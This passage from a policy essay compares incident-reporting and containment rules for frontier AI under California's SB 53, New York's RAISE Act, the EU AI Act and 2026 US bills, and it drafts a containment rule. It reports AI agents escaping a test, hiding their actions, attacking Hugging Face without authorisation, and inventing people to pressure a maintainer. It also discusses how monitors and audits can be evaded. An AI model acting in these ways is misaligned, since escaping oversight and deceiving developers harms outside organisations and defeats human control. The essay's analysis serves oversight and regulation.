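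A loss of control could therefore be reportable if it broke one person's arm, and deception might be reportable even if it injured nobody. But Booth was right about the main problem, that most serious failures don't have to be reported. If a foreign spy copied the complete weights of GPT-6 Astra, these laws would not require OpenAI to report the theft unless someone got hurt.

Earlier versions of both laws were broader. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. In New York, Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote in a post that Booth quotes that the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack. He blamed industry lobbying for the later change.

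Whether the attack counts as deception is a close question. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) divides the definition into three parts. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer, it must have done so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and the episode must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the first two were arguably met. They thought the third would be the hardest to satisfy, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

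They wrote in July, before the public knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The August investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that some had disguised their actions, so the first part now looks stronger. The third part is still doubtful. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the statutes list as routes to catastrophe. But a lawyer could reasonably reply that breaking into an AI company falls far short of killing 50 people.

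Other incidents from 2026 are easier to classify. In the UK AISI test, the agent that invented people to pressure a software maintainer lied to an outsider rather than its developer, so those lies would not count under the fourth category.

The reporting deadline also differs between the states. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York will allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

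Even a timely report may contain very little. The standard form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether internal use was involved. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to ask how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long detection took, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Whether there had been earlier warnings was the most important fact about the OpenAI incident. New York's regulator has the power to make rules requiring more information after an incident, and it should make them early.

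### The European Union

The EU AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must test the model, including by trying to attack it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware that runs it. Following the Code of Practice published in July 2025 is one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Act.

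Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must assess cyber offence and loss of control, among other risks. They must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. Their security plans must name the kinds of attackers they are meant to stop. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could become a loophole if companies don't look very hard.

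The Code's reporting rule suits containment much better than the American rules do. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model may have been involved, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would very likely qualify. But the Act excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not apply to it.

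Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce these duties. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

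OpenAI published a framework in May to show how its practices match both SB 53 and the Code, which suggests that large companies can comply with both at once. The European rules may be getting weaker. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* compares OpenAI's proposals for testing, assessment and reporting to rules that Brussels had "just agreed to thin out".

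### The American proposals of 2026

The main federal proposals range from a reporting duty to a power to block releases.

| Proposal | Trigger | Evidence required | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (House, June) | Dangerous capability, security breach or safety incident | Report within seven days | Commerce Department sets the thresholds | Unclear |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House, July) | Large models; emergency powers after a "covered incident" | Ability to shut the model down; report within 15 days | Homeland Security Department | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
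| FRONTIER Act (House, July) | Frontier developers, with more duties for the largest | Assessment by licensed outside verifiers | Commerce Department, in emergencies | Suspension of development or release; fines unclear |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (Senate) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Participation in federal testing | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft (Senate) | The most capable models | Undecided | Federal government, subject to the courts | Blocked release; fines unclear |
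| Anthropic's proposal | Risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Periodic evaluation by registered outsiders | Commerce Department | Blocked release; fines unclear |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable models, before public release | CAISI evaluation and yearly audits | The developer | Unspecified |

Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran's reporting bill could cover many incidents that the state laws miss. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents. A warning about a model's abilities could therefore reach Congress before the model hurts anyone.

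Moran also joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in proposing the kill switch. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to limit or shut down a model after a covered incident. Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown, a model hiding its actions from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, and could also go to court.

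Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover that attack. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a court might decide that the exclusion ended when the agents left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Adding a sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a model reaches a system outside the test would fix this.

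The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development, as well as its release, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to take part in federal testing before deployment, but it doesn't set a standard that models must meet.

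The negotiators of the other Senate bill had not published a text by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. The senators were still arguing over who should run the tests. Ted Cruz said the talks were about biological or nuclear threats. If the final text covered only those, a model could be extremely good at hacking and still not be subject to the law.

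Anthropic's plan is more specific about who evaluates companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, citing Politico, reports that the company being evaluated could pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not affect their independence. That condition will be hard to enforce, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks them to be.

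OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes making CAISI's evaluations mandatory without letting CAISI block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain what it did about them. OpenAI's proposal for reporting incidents mentioned only "deployed models", so it would not have covered the attack that OpenAI's test models carried out a month later.

To its credit, OpenAI has since changed its position. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for prompt written notice to any organisation whose security a model gets past, explicitly including attacks during development or evaluation. He also wanted to require developers to monitor for misaligned behaviour and demonstrate that their safeguards work. These proposals are closer to a containment law than anything in the June blueprint.

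The sponsors may soon have to reintroduce their bills, because any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both houses in November, which helps Lieu, Trahan, Blumenthal and Klobuchar, though most of these efforts also have Republican sponsors. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Lieu had already proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if his party won the House. President Trump could still veto a bill. In September, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", two weeks before he signed the voluntary accord.

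### Choosing a kind of law

These proposals use five main tools: disclosure, audits, licences, liability and shutdown orders. The Hugging Face attack is a useful case for comparing them because much is known about how it happened.

Disclosure would have helped only if OpenAI had revealed that its monitors did not cover its riskiest tests, which a company is unlikely to volunteer. A competent auditor could have found this gap in monitoring, and a licence requirement for the test network could have forced OpenAI to close it before the test began.

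Liability would have let Hugging Face claim compensation, and fear of lawsuits might have made OpenAI more careful. But victims can't sue over an intrusion they never notice, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice. The RAISE Act also creates no right for private parties to sue over violations.

A shutdown order would have come too late, because the agents made their last significant attack on Hugging Face about a week before OpenAI worked out that it was responsible. A kill switch is still worth having, especially against a longer attack, but someone has to know when to use it. It also can't stop a model whose stolen weights are running on someone else's computers.

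The government can already use export controls as a crude shutdown order. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic's models in June, after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. A statute with a defined trigger and a right of appeal would be fairer to companies than an improvised order and would also cover dangers unrelated to foreign customers.

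Audits and licences are the most promising tools for containment because they can work before anything goes wrong. They also have to begin with internal use. Arnold and Llerena argue that transparency laws should focus less on deployment and more on non-public models.

The burden of proof may matter even more than the choice of tool, because it decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a model completes 300 varied test runs without an escape. The true escape rate could plausibly be anything from zero to about 1 per cent. If the government has to prove that the model is dangerous, it can't, so the release goes ahead. The same results would delay the release if the developer had to prove that the rate is below one in 1,000.

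*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to write a "national security case", much like a safety case, before deploying a frontier system. After an incident, a government agency would help revise the company's security and safety procedures. Putting the burden on developers is the right default for models that can attack hardened networks, since the developer has the information and can stop at any time, but it would be excessive for an ordinary chatbot.

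Congress would also have to decide whether a federal law overrides state laws. OpenAI's blueprint, the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would all override them, at least for frontier safety. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan limited the override to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Companies reasonably object to following many slightly different rules. But a weak federal law that cancelled stronger state laws would leave the public worse off than no federal law.

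California and New York can each let a company follow a federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's own, if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. This is a sensible compromise, and Congress could extend it to the rest of frontier safety by overriding state laws only where the federal standard is at least as strong.

### A minimal containment rule

A short containment rule might read like this:

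1. **Coverage.** The rule applies to any model that can break into a hardened network without human help, and to any model whose developer can't rule this out. It applies from the first test, including tests by contractors.
2. **Isolation.** While any cyber safeguard is reduced, the model may reach only the systems on an approved list. An assessor chosen by the regulator must first try to get past the barriers.
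3. **Monitoring.** The developer must monitor every run as it happens. After a serious alarm, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.
4. **Notice.** If the model reaches a system it should not have reached, the developer must tell the owner within 24 hours of finding out and the regulator within 72 hours, whether or not there was any harm.
5. **Release.** Before wide deployment, the developer must submit evidence that it has followed the rule and that its misuse safeguards have withstood expert attack. The regulator has 30 days to approve or refuse, and the developer can appeal to a court.

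The penalty would be a share of revenue, since a fixed fine of $1 million would hardly matter to a company that earns billions.

A developer could comply on paper by buying one well-isolated test network, showing it to the assessor, and running most of its tests elsewhere. The rule as written might not stop this. It needs to require developers to list all their test environments and let the assessor choose some to inspect without warning.

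Suppose that 5 per cent of the developer's environments have a forbidden connection. If the assessor inspects 20 at random from a large number, the chance of finding at least one bad one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64 per cent.

With 60 inspections, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. Software that checks every environment before every run would be even better, and the assessor could then focus on whether that software works.

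The developer could also set its monitor so that serious alarms almost never sound. To prevent this, the assessor should test the monitor with staged escapes. If alarms do sound, tired or ambitious staff might label each one false and carry on, much as OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the alert on 27 June. The assessor should therefore review a sample of dismissed alarms.

A subtler weakness of the notice rule is that the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has no duty to report them. Anthropic found its own cases only because it searched for them. The rule should require regular searches of all test records, and the reporting period should start, as it does in New York, when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred.

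These changes would make it difficult for a company to appear compliant without doing much of what the law requires. A company could still hide a whole network from the assessor, and the best hope then is that an employee reports it. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers, but its new protections are mainly for staff whose jobs involve critical safety incidents. The engineer who notices a hidden network may have a different job, so a containment law should protect everyone who works at the company.

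### Objections

The most common objection is delay. If every model needs approval, American companies may lose weeks on each release, or months if the regulator is slow. House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned Congress not to "smother American innovation". To limit delays, OpenAI proposes a legal deadline, after which the developer could release the model without penalty even if CAISI had not finished.

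A deadline is a good idea, but missing it shouldn't mean automatic approval for the most dangerous models, because a regulator short of staff would then approve them by default. A better law would allow one short extension, for stated reasons, and pay for enough assessors. Much of a containment check also doesn't depend on the model, so an assessor can inspect a test network while the model is still in training, then recheck only what changes. The four weeks that OpenAI took to prepare Astra for release would have been enough for much of the remaining work.

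Critics also doubt that regulators have the skill to judge these systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the OpenAI blueprint of the same title, argues that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on methods that do not yet exist. Qualified assessors are also scarce. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, describes two laws that California passed in September to help with this. One gives the state until January 2028 to designate independent verification organisations, and the other gives it until January 2029 to set up a register of AI auditors.

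Those dates are far off for such a fast-moving field. But this objection is much stronger against some requirements than others. Nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model is aligned, whereas checking that a test computer has no route to the internet is ordinary engineering and would have prevented most of the failures of 2026. A regulator could enforce that part of the rule now and add harder requirements as the methods improve.

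Regulators face concerns from companies about leaked secrets and from the public about too much secrecy. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries. More than two dozen advocates have asked the White House to release its classified testing framework, and the non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it, according to LaCasse.

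The rule and whether a company passed it should both be public. Agencies also need to share what they learn with each other. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, even though the federal government will probably have to act on them. They also point out that the EU AI Act allows Europe to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, so a report filed in the EU could help protect hospitals in the United States.

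The hardest objection is that an American law can't make a Chinese laboratory isolate its tests, and that restrictions on American products prevent less misuse if attackers can get an equally capable foreign or open-weight model.

But a company is still responsible when its own agents break out of a test, even if other models are available. A rule requiring isolation and monitoring during tests is therefore worthwhile even if no other country adopts it. It also creates little competitive disadvantage, because it doesn't make the finished model less capable.

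Open-weight developers in the United States could follow the same rules during testing, but once they publish a model's weights, they can't monitor or shut down other people's copies. A law that required developers to keep those powers over every model would in effect ban open release. Lehane warns against letting frontier safety policy become "open-weights policy by another name", and he is right about most open models, since they are well behind the frontier. For a model that can break into hardened networks by itself, a ban on publishing the weights may be justified, because the developer could not contain the model after publication. The law should state any such ban openly and set the capability level at which it applies.
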